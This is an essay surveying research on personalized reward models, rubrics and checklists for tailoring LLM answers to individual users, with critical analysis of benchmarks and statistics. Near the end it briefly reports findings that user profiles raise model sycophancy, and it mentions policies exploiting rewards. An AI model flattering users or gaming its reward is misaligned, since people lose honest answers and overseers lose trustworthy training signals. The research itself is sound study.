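The other answers reach 17/27, or 63%, of the chosen answer's total. Without the bullet-point criterion they would reach 14/18, or 78%, so that criterion accounts for 15 points of the difference. Without the criterion on avoiding subjective advice they would reach 67%, a change of 4 points. Without the accuracy criterion they would fall to 44%, so its value is negative. P-Check sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, which gives weights of 0.8 for bullet points, 0.2 for avoiding subjective advice and 0 for accuracy.

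Accuracy gets no weight because people with opposite tastes would want it too. This is a sensible way to find out what is personal about a user, but the resulting checklist is unsafe as the only standard. P-Check converts the weights into the labels Essential, Important and Optional, and would label accuracy Optional. A system that uses these weights therefore also needs minimum standards that apply to every user. Seo and Lee similarly advise developers to combine their method with separate safety policies.

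The answers in step 3 are also invented. The user never saw them and might have liked some. Seo and Lee therefore use them only to weight the criteria, not to propose new ones.

Finally, Seo and Lee train a 3-billion-parameter model to write labelled checklists from the summary and the question alone. An LLM judge scores each answer on every criterion, and the weighted total is the reward. They trained the model on PRISM users and tested it on other PRISM users and on people from Chatbot Arena and BESPOKE, a benchmark for personalized answers by assistants that search the web. The table shows how often a judge based on an 8-billion-parameter model predicted people's preferences.

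| Version | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 52.8% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| With a checklist but no weights | 60.0% | 58.5% | 66.7% |
| With weights but no answers for other users | 63.5% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| Full method | 65.1% | 61.6% | 75.5% |

Most of the gain comes from having a checklist at all. A model trained to write free-form reasons from the same information about the user reached only 55.5% on PRISM, so the extra information doesn't explain the gain. The answers written for other users, which are meant to isolate personal taste, add 1.7 to 3.3 points. The margins of error are about two points either way, so the evidence for this part of the method is promising but thin. Across the three datasets and two sizes of judge, average accuracy rose 10.4 percentage points, from 53.2% to 63.6%. Seo and Lee report this as a 19.61% improvement, which is relative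 to the starting accuracy.

A checklist may never capture some tastes. Seo and Lee mention that people respond to tone, pacing and "feel", which are hard to write as rules. A wrong criterion can also do more damage than a vague persona, because the judge scores every answer against it.

### A different rubric for each situation

P-GenRM writes a new persona and rubric for every question, because the same person may want a short answer while driving and a livelier one in a casual chat. *P-GenRM* includes two rubrics written for the same PRISM user, one for a request for music recommendations and one for a question about whether people are responsible for their immoral actions. The weights in each rubric add up to 100.

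| Criterion | Music | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 25 |
| Clear, fluent writing | 15 | 20 |
| Philosophical engagement | none | 15 |
| Creativity | 10 | none |
| Variety of ideas | 10 | none |
| Values and openness | 10 | 5 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 |

The rubrics adapt to the situation, but much of the change comes from the question. Almost anyone who asks about moral responsibility would want some philosophy in the answer. Helpfulness, accuracy and clarity account for 65 points in one rubric and 75 in the other, and most users would want those too. P-GenRM has no step like P-Check's that removes criteria everybody shares. It also has no minimum standard that every response must meet. Safety is one weighted criterion among several, so other qualities can outweigh it.

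The developers, at Alibaba, train P-GenRM in three stages:

1. It learns to reproduce written evaluations by o3, an OpenAI model. For each example, o3 sees some of the user's past choices and any criteria the user has stated. It writes a persona, derives weighted criteria and scores the answers. The developers filter these examples before using them.
2. In reinforcement learning, P-GenRM no longer sees the stated criteria and has to infer them from a few choices. It earns 1 point if it scores the user's chosen answer above the rejected one, and up to 0.5 points if an LLM judge finds that its evaluation covers the stated criteria. Where a user stated none, a language model makes up a plausible set from the user's choices.
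3. The developers gradually add harder pairs of answers and reward only the correct choice.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 56.4% before training to 66.8%, 71.1% and 72.7% after the three stages. On PRISM it rose from 52.0% to 57.1%, 63.8% and 65.3%. Rewarding the model for covering the stated criteria added only about one percentage point on each dataset. The model therefore gets most of its accuracy from learning to predict choices, and a correct prediction doesn't prove that the criteria behind it are the user's real reasons.

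In the paper's main result, P-GenRM outperforms the strongest earlier personalized reward model by 2.31 percentage points, averaged over the two datasets and two model sizes. That earlier model combined fine-tuning with SynthesizeMe's personas.

P-GenRM uses three of the user's past choices. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The developers say accuracy jumps at three because that is the fewest choices that can show a consistent pattern. But three choices between two answers have only eight possible outcomes, so by themselves they give little information about a person. The user's questions provide some further clues, and the rest has to come from what the model learned about people in general during training.

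### Borrowing judgements from similar users

P-GenRM has little information about each user, but it can make its predictions more accurate by doing more computation for each one. It can write several rubrics for the same user, score the answers with each and average the scores, which reduces some of the errors from individual rubrics. It can also use other users' preferences. The developers sort users with similar inferred preferences into 50 groups, called prototypes. For a new question, P-GenRM finds the most similar users in the nearest group and scores the answers as each of them would.

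The final score is the average over the user's own rubrics plus the average over the similar users, so the similar users as a group count as much as the user. If the user's own rubrics give answer A an average of 7 and answer B a 6, but the similar users' rubrics give A a 5 and B a 7, B wins by 13 to 12. Adding the group's scores may correct a bad guess about the user, but it may also outweigh a real difference between the user and the group.

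| Rubrics used for each prediction | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of the user's own | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 of the user's own | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 32 of the user's own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 of the user's own and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 of the user's own and 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The best combination adds an average of 3 points to the basic model, which is the further gain the paper reports from extra computation. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the similar users. Thirty-two rubrics for the user alone did almost as well, and the remaining differences of 0.3 and 0.4 points are smaller than the standard errors. The main advantage of using similar users is that the mixed version needs 24 rubrics instead of 32. The entire gain disappeared with 16 similar users instead of eight.

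In the last row of the table, P-GenRM judges a person's choices using only other people's records. Accuracy was 6.7 points lower on Chatbot Arena and 8.1 points lower on PRISM than with the same number of the user's own rubrics. If the rubrics reflected only general quality, the swap should have made no difference. The other people were the most similar users available, so strangers would probably have lowered accuracy further. PARL's experiments with users' writing lack this kind of evidence.

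### Fifty rated turns from each of five people

Palate, the benchmark in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, uses much richer records from far fewer people. Five volunteers held long conversations with a role-playing chatbot and rated its replies from 1 to 5, producing 5,133 user turns, or about 1,000 each. A language model writes each volunteer's rubric from 50 of their turns, selected to cover the range of ratings. For each turn, the model gets the recent conversation, the volunteer's message, the chatbot's reply, the rating and what the volunteer wrote next.

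The prompt, which is the same for everyone, instructs the model to compare replies that the user rated high and low in similar situations, or replies of similar general quality. If two replies are equally fluent and faithful to the character but the user gave one a 5 and the other a 2, neither quality can explain the difference. The resulting rubric separates a "universal floor" from four "drivers", the things that particularly raise or lower this user's satisfaction. It also describes what earns each rating and how to interpret the user's next message. The prompt forbids shortcuts such as using a reply's length as a sign of satisfaction.

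| User | Drivers |
|---|---|
| U1 | A story that gets somewhere; a character who takes the initiative; approval that isn't overdone; a detailed, logical world |
| U2 | Freedom to decide what their own character does; awkward reserve; a partner who remembers and gives something back; warmth that builds slowly through deeds |
| U3 | Care shown in a tough way; tension that stays within limits; playful banter; a relationship unlike any other |
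| U4 | Control of actions and facts; feelings that are hinted at; information they can act on; relevant openings for the next turn |
| U5 | A partner who stays engaged; honesty about weakness; wit between equals; tenderness only with permission |

These criteria are more distinctive than "values helpfulness", and a reply could please U3 and annoy U2. But some repeat Palate's general rubric, which already covers whether the chatbot avoids controlling the user's character and leaves a natural hook for the next turn. For U2's freedom to act and U4's openings for the next turn, the personal rubric mostly changes the emphasis.

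The developers tested the rubrics on whole conversations that the rubric-writing model had not seen. They paired replies from the same conversation that the user had rated differently, and checked whether a judge with the rubric ranked them in the same order as the user had. They used pairs because most ratings were high, so a judge that gave every reply the same high score would have had a small average error. The test covers 1,206 turns and 20,477 pairs. Tied scores count as half right, and guessing would get 50%. In two of the four conditions, the judge could also read the user's next message.

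| User | Personal rubric | General rubric | Personal rubric, with next message | General rubric, with next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 49.4% | 41.0% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| U2 | 52.4% | 57.4% | 54.4% | 55.6% |
| U3 | 65.8% | 42.1% | 71.2% | 47.9% |
| U4 | 58.5% | 52.9% | 74.3% | 62.1% |
| U5 | 49.4% | 46.9% | 52.6% | 42.7% |
| Average | 55.1% | 48.0% | 61.3% | 50.7% |

A reward model has to score a reply before any real user has reacted to it. The relevant average for that purpose is 55.1%, not the 61.3% the paper emphasizes, and for U1 and U5 the personal rubric did no better than guessing. Excluding U3 shrinks the personal rubric's lead over the general one from 7.1 points to 2.9. These figures would be easier to judge alongside a measure of how consistent each volunteer's own choices were.

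The personal rubric had another advantage because the model that wrote it had seen 50 rated replies, while the general rubric came from earlier benchmarks and expert advice. Some of what the model learned from those ratings may apply to anyone who enjoys this kind of role-play. Scoring U3's conversations with U4's rubric would show how much is specific to U3, but the published comparison doesn't include this test.

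Palate trains a simulator for each volunteer, so it can supply a next message even when no real user is present. A judge shown a real message and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. It made this mistake only 24.2% of the time when the simulated message came from a prompted model with a profile of the user. But the 61.3% figure comes from real reactions, and simulated ones may be less informative.

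The developers then had the five simulators talk to 16 chatbots and scored the conversations with the personal rubrics. Four chatbots came first for at least one user. Some margins were tiny. For U1, Qwen3-Max scored 4.37 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4.35 on a rubric that matched the order of U1's real ratings only 54% of the time. The volunteers didn't rank the 16 chatbots, so no one can check whether they would have picked the same winners.

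Five people are enough to show that one procedure can produce clearly different rubrics and that such a rubric can work well for somebody, but too few to estimate well how often it would work. The personal rubric beat the general one for four of the five. Even if the volunteers were a random sample of users, that result would be compatible with success for anywhere between 28% and 99% of people. The volunteers probably aren't typical either, since they were willing to write a thousand messages to a role-playing chatbot. Their thousands of rated turns make each person's result more precise but don't increase the number of people sampled.

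### Data needed, new users and real judgements

| Method | Record used for each user | What a new user needs | Who provided the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Up to 10 texts | Several texts of their own | Real writers, who didn't rate anything as readers |
| P-Check | Past choices, summarised | Some past choices | Real people's preferences |
| P-GenRM | 3 past choices | 3 choices, plus help from similar users | Real people's choices; LLM judges in a separate test for new users |
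| Palate | 50 rated turns, selected from hundreds | A new set of ratings | The same five people, in later tests on unseen conversations |

PARL's ten texts are easy to obtain from someone who already writes reviews, and the model that proposes criteria needs no retraining for a new person. With two texts, however, the best imitation outscored the user's own reviews by 0.7 points. The user's reviews led by 0.2 points with five texts and by 1.9 with eight. For Palate, a developer who wants examples of both good and bad replies has to collect many more than 50 turns, because a satisfied user rarely gives a low rating (U1's average was 4.74 out of 5).

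P-Check has the best evidence that it works for new users. None of its test users appeared in training, and the data record real people's preferences. Seo and Lee also grouped users by how much history they had. P-Check's accuracy stayed fairly stable for users with the least history, while the other tested methods became less accurate.

The new-user test in *P-GenRM* is much weaker. It used LaMP-QA, a collection of personal questions in three subject areas that has no recorded choices between answers. The developers had six language models answer the questions, and three LLM judges scored the answers against criteria taken from what each user had said they needed. P-GenRM then ranked the six models in each subject area, using three items from each user's history. Its rankings correlated with the judges' at 0.638 on average, compared with 0.619 for a general model almost 30 times its size.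 With only six models to rank, the smallest possible change in a subject's correlation is 0.057. P-GenRM was one such step ahead in two subjects and one step behind in the third. The test also compares rankings averaged over many users, so it doesn't measure how well P-GenRM predicts an individual's preferences.

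## How well reward models predict individual preferences

The PARL, P-Check, P-GenRM and Palate papers each test their own method on different data, so their results aren't directly comparable. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 reward models on the same task, which is to pick the answer that suits a particular person from a pair. The benchmark also allows a comparison between a model that has to infer the person's criteria and one that is given them.

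### Answers that meet or avoid a user's needs

The questions come from StackExchange, a group of websites where people post a question as a title and explain what they need in the text below it. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) turned such posts into a benchmark, which was later used for P-GenRM's new-user test. Salemi and Zamani hid the explanatory text and had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, extract from it the points that an answer should cover, about five per question. Annotators checked these points against the hidden text for 100 questions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 on average. The points form a personal rubric for that one question, and the person's earlier posts serve as the user record.

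For each question, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model, write two answers of at most 100 words. Both prompts contained the question and up to ten of the user's earlier posts. The prompt for the preferred answer listed the criteria as things the user expected, while the prompt for the rejected answer listed them as things the user did not expect and told the model to avoid them. This produced 2,830 pairs about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

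One user asked, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The criteria from the hidden text include communication with the supervisor, a comparison of methodologies and the effect on productivity. The preferred answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and moving towards a newer discipline. The rejected answer recommends much the same move but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor.

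Five annotators divided the pairs and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and how well it met the criteria. The researchers had answers rewritten if the annotators found fault with them, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The annotators were again judging on behalf of other people, but this time they had criteria drawn from the user's own words.

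### Inferring criteria and applying them

The table shows how often some of the models preferred the answer that met the criteria. Guessing would get 50%.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with the true criteria | 97.78% | 99.09% | 98.60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.36% | 75.94% | 75.51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.28% | 70.68% | 73.56% |
| InternLM2 7B, a conventional reward model | 65.97% | 71.69% | 74.95% |
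| GPT-5.1 | 65.45% | 70.88% | 66.76% |
| VPL | 58.27% | 67.31% | 67.01% |
| SynthesizeMe | 59.97% | 58.34% | 62.35% |

Without the criteria, no model did better than 75.94% in any subject. Gemini 3 Flash made almost no mistakes with them, so its errors without them came from not knowing the criteria rather than from failing to recognise which answer met them. This matches Seo and Lee's finding that models apply personal checklists much better than they infer them. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model from another developer, scored the answers on each true criterion and preferred the right answer in 97.5% of pairs, so the result doesn't depend on Gemini recognising its own writing.

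But in the main experiment, Ma and colleagues gave the models only the question and the answers, without the user's earlier posts. The scores without the criteria therefore don't show that models are bad at inferring them. The 75.94% is the score from applying one general standard to every user, and the gap of more than 20 points shows how much the criteria improve it. Only a test that includes users' earlier posts can show whether models can infer the criteria.

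Applying criteria is also unusually easy in this benchmark, because one answer in each pair covers the criteria and the other deliberately avoids them. Two ordinary answers will often each cover some of the criteria. Salemi and Zamani had people compare 100 pairs of answers from two personalized systems, neither of which was told to avoid anything. When Qwen2.5-32B scored these answers on the true criteria, its scores matched the people's judgments 73% of the time.

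Conventional reward models can also struggle when the preference is in the prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to the same question in different styles, then write a separate request to suit each answer. When the question was how to define armed robbery, one request asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models scored the fitting answer higher in 69.97% of pairs. These requests describe a situation instead of listing criteria, so the model has to infer that teenagers need plain language. Criteria are easy to apply when they are explicit and only one answer meets them, and get harder to apply as either condition weakens.

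The missing criteria matter for writing answers too. Salemi and Zamani trained a "planner" model to predict a user's criteria from the question and the user's earlier posts, then gave its predictions to the model writing the answer. They report gains of 155–208% when they replaced the predictions with the true criteria. These figures must be ratios, with scores about 1.6 to 2.1 times as high, because answers based on the planner's predictions already scored 0.35 to 0.52 out of 1. A large improvement was likely because the judge scored the answers on the same criteria that the writing model had received.

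### Adding the user's earlier posts

When Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier posts to the input, the reward models became less accurate. They attribute this to training, since most reward models learn only from prompts and answers and aren't trained to use a person's history. They then trained a planner like Salemi and Zamani's to predict the user's criteria, and gave the reward models these predictions instead of the raw posts. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without posts, but the models were still much less accurate than with the true criteria. This is the paper's best evidence that inferring criteria is the hard step, because the models had information about the user and still gained little from it.

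The earlier posts contain personal information. Salemi and Zamani tested this by swapping the posts between users. Most of the methods in the previous section lack this check. The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's answers covered the true criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Information about the user | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.468 |
| A random user's posts | 0.374 |
| The user's own posts | 0.471 |
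| The user's own posts and the planner's predicted criteria | 0.534 |

Predictions were far more accurate with the user's own posts than with a stranger's, but hardly more accurate than with no posts at all. Adding the planner made the user's posts clearly useful. Some of that improvement may not be specific to the user, because the planner was trained on thousands of other people's questions and could have learned what people asking such a question generally want. Testing a planner given only the question would show how much of the improvement comes from the user's posts.

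Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model with and without a summary of the user. The summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject for models with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it in 10 of 15 for models with 3 billion. According to an appendix, some versions labelled "without profile" still received other context about the user, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the summary's effect. The most accurate model was a 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model without the summary, at 69–71%.

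The poor results of VPL and SynthesizeMe are weak evidence about how well the original methods work. Each user in the benchmark has only one question and no earlier choices between answers, so methods that learn from several choices lack the data they need. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and describe how they adapted each method. PAL normally learns weights for each user, but here a network predicts the weights from the user's five latest posts. SynthesizeMe normally tests its explanations on held-out choices, but the adapted version is an ordinary reward model with an optional persona. The researchers also trained all these models on Chatbot Arena users and tested them on StackExchange users.

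Some of the missing criteria probably can't be inferred from any record. The bored PhD student wanted a comparison of particular methodologies because of a problem in one project, and even someone who knew the student's tastes perfectly might not have guessed that. The student would probably have explained this to a real chatbot, or the chatbot could have asked, but the benchmark hides the explanation. The benchmark therefore measures what a person needs from one answer, which depends only partly on lasting preferences such as a liking for brevity.

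### What else separates the two answers

Ma and colleagues state that the two answers in a pair have similar general quality and differ only in how well they serve the user. Their own ratings also show a difference in general quality, though a smaller one. Each cell gives the average for preferred answers, then the average for rejected ones.

| Rating | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
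| Factual accuracy | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.99 / 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.98 / 4.50 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.97 / 4.30 |
| Meeting the criteria | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

An average gap of half a point in helpfulness can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose the rejected answer in the arts set was one point less helpful in half the pairs and equally helpful in the rest. A judge that used only helpfulness would get the first half right and guess correctly on half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. The real ratings may follow a different pattern, but general quality alone could plausibly explain the scores of models that know nothing about the user. But the annotators could see the criteria and may have rated an answer as less helpful because it missed them. In that case, part of the gap in helpfulness reflects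 personal preferences.

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues attribute the scores above 50% to an overlap between personal criteria and what people generally want. They accept that advice to talk to a supervisor is ordinary professional etiquette. The overlap in that example goes beyond etiquette, because the question was whether to tell the supervisor, and anybody asking that would want an answer. Ma and colleagues argue that the overlap is limited, since models without the criteria level off at 70–75%, and that the remaining 20 points or more represent truly personal preferences. That figure is better treated as an upper limit, because it also includes needs specific to one situation and mistakes by the models.

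Another appendix tests whether reward models could have relied on differences in style. Simple classifiers that saw only function words (such as "the" and "of"), or only measures such as sentence length and punctuation, told preferred answers from rejected ones with 61–65% accuracy. This is well above chance and not far below what many of the reward models achieved, though Ma and colleagues find it reassuring. They have stronger evidence from rewording every answer, which changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. However, one model scored 62.0% on the original answers in this test, compared with an average of 68.5% in the main results.

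The rewriting test didn't include Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest and also wrote the answers. Because it wrote both answers in every pair, a bias toward its own style wouldn't favour either one, but it might still identify the kind of answer it writes when prompted to avoid something. Its lead over InternLM2 across all 2,830 pairs is about 3.4 points, so discounting that lead would leave the gap between the top score and the score from the true criteria much the same.

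### From ranking answers to producing them

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models that are better at choosing the right answer from a pair also lead to better answers for the user. They ran two experiments with six conventional reward models. In one, a small policy wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one, a procedure called best-of-N. In the other, they trained the policy on the reward. Qwen2.5-32B then scored the resulting answers against the true criteria. The researchers ranked the six reward models by these scores and compared this ranking with the benchmark's. They conclude that benchmark accuracy is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

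Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that training a separate policy for every user costs too much, so a practical system has to use the personal reward while it writes. In reward-guided decoding, the policy proposes several possible next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest combined score:

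score = log π(token) + λ × r(token)

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to the token, r is the personal reward, and λ is the reward's weight. The policy is the same for everyone.

The usual measure of a reward model looks at r alone. Rezk and colleagues introduce *policy accuracy*, which is how often the combined score, added up over the whole answer, is higher for the answer the user preferred. Suppose a user prefers answer A to answer B:

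| | Log-probability | Reward | Combined score, λ = 2 | Combined score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −40 | 1.5 | −37 | −25 |
| Answer B | −36 | 1.0 | −34 | −26 |

The reward model is right in both cases. With λ at 2, however, the policy's bias towards B outweighs the reward, so the pair counts as a failure for policy accuracy. Raising λ to 10 fixes this pair but also amplifies the reward model's mistakes. Guided decoding adds another difficulty because the reward model has to score an unfinished answer at every step, and most reward models are trained on complete ones.

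Rezk and colleagues compared personalized and pooled reward models on TLDR, a dataset of choices between summaries, and on PRISM. On TLDR, LoRe had a reward accuracy of 82.6% and a policy accuracy of about 81%. A method with a separate small network for each user had a reward accuracy of 76.8%, but its policy accuracy was 50–55%, lower than the 62–65% the policy achieved with no reward.

Rezk and colleagues found that no personalized method beat a pooled reward model at predicting what real people chose on PRISM. The pooled model was right on 64.5% of all held-out choices by new users, compared with 62.7% for PReF, 62.5% for PAL and 60.3% for VPL. These reward models had only half a billion parameters, so larger ones might use the personal information better. Rezk and colleagues also point out that PReF's original experiments on PRISM used preferences simulated by GPT-4o-mini. In those experiments,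 50 simulated users judged every pair of answers, whereas real PRISM users mostly had conversations that nobody else had.

On PRISM, VPL had much lower reward accuracy than the pooled model, but their policy accuracies were close. VPL led by one or two points with the two smaller policies and trailed by less than a point with the two larger ones. The paper describes this as a complete inversion of the ranking, with VPL having the best policy accuracy, which overstates the detailed results.

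### Comparing generated titles with real ones

Policy accuracy still measures how a system ranks existing answers. To test what a system writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and paper titles. The preferred title is the real one, and the rejected title comes from another paper on a similar subject. Rezk and colleagues also have the system write its own title and compare it with the real one using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words from 0 to 100. The table shows results for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

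| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | none | not reported | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Pooled reward, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | none | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples from the user in the prompt | none | not reported | 48.9 |

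The pooled reward was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the real ones. Averaging the pooled reward over tokens gave the highest policy accuracy in the table but much worse titles. For policies with 3 billion parameters or more, putting the user's past examples in the prompt beat every reward-guided method, but it didn't help the smallest policy.

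Rezk and colleagues conclude that how accurately a reward ranks responses has no relation to how well a model writes when guided by it. Their test may partly explain this. Since the rejected title belongs to a different paper, a model can often pick the real one by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. This would explain why a pooled reward reached 85% accuracy. Reward accuracy on Pref-LaMP may therefore be a poor measure of how well a reward captures personal style. Two very different rewards could also have produced identical ROUGE scores because tuning had set λ so low that neither changed many words.

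The experiment shows why a reward model should not be used to evaluate its own results. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, the reward model GenARM scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones in 99.8% of cases, but the guided titles were slightly less similar to the real titles (45.2 against 45.5).

### Whether the two results conflict

The two papers draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how well it worked in use. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

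| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, picking the best of 16 answers | 6 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues, training the policy | 6 | 0.37 |
| Rezk and colleagues, policy accuracy on TLDR | 8 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Rezk and colleagues, policy accuracy on PRISM | 8 | 0.25 to 0.43 |

None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. A Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 with six models, or about 0.74 with eight, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A random ordering of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The same caution applies to the slightly negative correlations between accuracy and ROUGE on Pref-LaMP, which Rezk and colleagues read as a sign that policies were exploiting the rewards.

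Ma and colleagues respond to doubts about their small sample by saying that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, with a margin of error of about three points. That makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation still covers only six models. They also report a score of 0.92 out of 1 on NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. But by their formula, any ranking of six models that puts the right one first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. InternLM2 7B came first both on the benchmark and in use, which accounts for nearly all of the score. The smallest InternLM2 was the least accurate model on the benchmark but came second in use.

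Accuracy on their benchmark predicted performance better than accuracy on Ryan and colleagues' selected Chatbot Arena and PRISM choices, where accuracy's correlations with performance were between 0.03 and 0.14. But their benchmark had an advantage because it uses the same questions and criteria as the performance test. Rezk and colleagues ask whether reward accuracy is good enough for choosing a method, and by either paper's results it isn't.

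The papers also differ in the rewards they test. The first uses six general reward models that have no information about the user and mostly score finished answers, while the second tests personalized rewards on unfinished answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) provides evidence that suggests this difference matters. It reports that a personalized ranking model was the best at picking one of 64 finished answers on all nine datasets, ahead of four general reward models. When the same model guided the writing of an answer, the results on seven of the datasets were only between those of a single unselected answer and the best of four. A personalized reward can therefore be useful for selecting answers but poor at guiding how they are written, though generating 64 answers to every question is slow and expensive.

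For general reward models too, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. One reason is that accuracy counts every pair equally, while selection depends on the highest-scoring answer. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, the best reward model was right on about 70% of pairs but ranked the fitting answer first among four only 49% of the time, because one overrated alternative is enough to displace it. With 16 or 64 answers, there are many more chances for that to happen.

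## Training an assistant on personal rewards

A developer can use a personal rubric to pick the best of several answers or to revise a draft. The rubric can also be included as text in the prompt or used as a reward in training that changes the model's weights. These methods differ in the resources they need for each user and in how much harm a mistake in the rubric can do.

### The cost of each user

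Picking among several answers and revising an answer both leave the model unchanged, but they take extra computing for every answer. Picking the best of 16 answers requires writing and judging all 16. PREFINE's loop of criticism and revision can take 15 language model calls for one story. Stating preferences in the prompt adds only a few sentences of input.

Training a separate model for each user shifts the burden to storage and training. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so copies for a million users would need 16 petabytes. An adapter, a small set of extra weights for a shared model, might take 40 MB, or 40 terabytes for a million users. *PersonalLLM* (2025) considers it impractical to train even an adapter for every user, partly because most people provide too little data. In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also object that fine-tuning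 is too slow for new users.

Developers can avoid these costs by training one model for all users. The model gets each user's record in its prompt and learns to use it, so adding a new user requires only their record.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Stored for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of 16 answers | 15 more answers, and judging all 16 | Rubric |
| Revising a draft | Up to seven critiques and seven revisions | Rubric |
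| Stating preferences in the prompt | A longer prompt | A few sentences |
| Training a model for each user | None | Adapter or full copy of the model |
| Training one model for everybody | A longer prompt | User record |

### Picking an answer or stating the preference

Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, evaluated routers that choose which of several language models' answers to a prompt the user will see. Against a baseline that always uses the model with the highest average utility, a router that knew only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54%, and one that also knew the user's preferences had 65%. If 50% means no improvement, knowing the user's preferences accounts for 11 of the 15 points gained. The personalized router also picked models with lower average benchmark scores, which suggests that benchmark rankings miss some of what individual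 users value.

Stating the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as personalized routing, and combining the two worked better still. Prompting takes much less computation, because this kind of router needs a finished answer from every model. Choosing a model before any has answered avoids the extra computation, but it performed worse because the router had to predict what each model would write.

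These win rates are based on estimated preferences, not on real users' choices between the routed answer and the baseline's. If the same estimates are used to pick an answer and to score it, overestimating an answer can cause the router to pick it and the pick to be counted as a win. *PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) tested its router on users simulated by a language model, so its results also depend on how closely those simulated users match real people.

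Prompting did worse with real people in PRISM-X, but those prompts contained demographics or summaries of past conversations, which may be less useful than a direct statement of what the user wants.

People's own words can reveal a lot about their preferences. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 reviews that people had written on Amazon and Goodreads, along with descriptions of products and books. Without further training, the model predicted those people's choices about as well as a conventional recommendation system trained on around a million interactions. A complaint about slow openings in a review is more informative than a click because it applies to many books rather than recording a single choice.

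Personal information in the prompt can also make answers worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that user profiles and stored memories increased sycophancy and irrelevant personalization, and narrowed answers towards known preferences. One remedy is to include only the information relevant to the question. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), selecting the relevant values for each question worked better than putting the user's whole value profile in the prompt. Combining this selection with a change to the model's weights or internal activations worked best.

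### Rubric-aware self-distillation

Training with a rubric usually gives the whole answer a single score. If a 300-token answer meets two of three criteria, it might get 0.67, which doesn't show which words helped. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, use the rubric to guide every token instead. Their method, GRASP, uses questions from LaMP-QA, whose criteria come from the explanations users wrote below their questions. It works in three steps:

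1. A model called the student receives the question and up to ten of the user's earlier posts, and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the same information plus the user's criteria. At each point in the student's answer, it calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

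The loss at each point is

loss = Σ p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. In one example, the answer begins "Given your". The teacher gives the next token, "cat", a probability of 0.99, but the untrained student gives it only 0.00004. That token contributes about 10 to the loss. After training, the student's probability is 0.87 and the contribution is about 0.13. The student then answers without being given the criteria.

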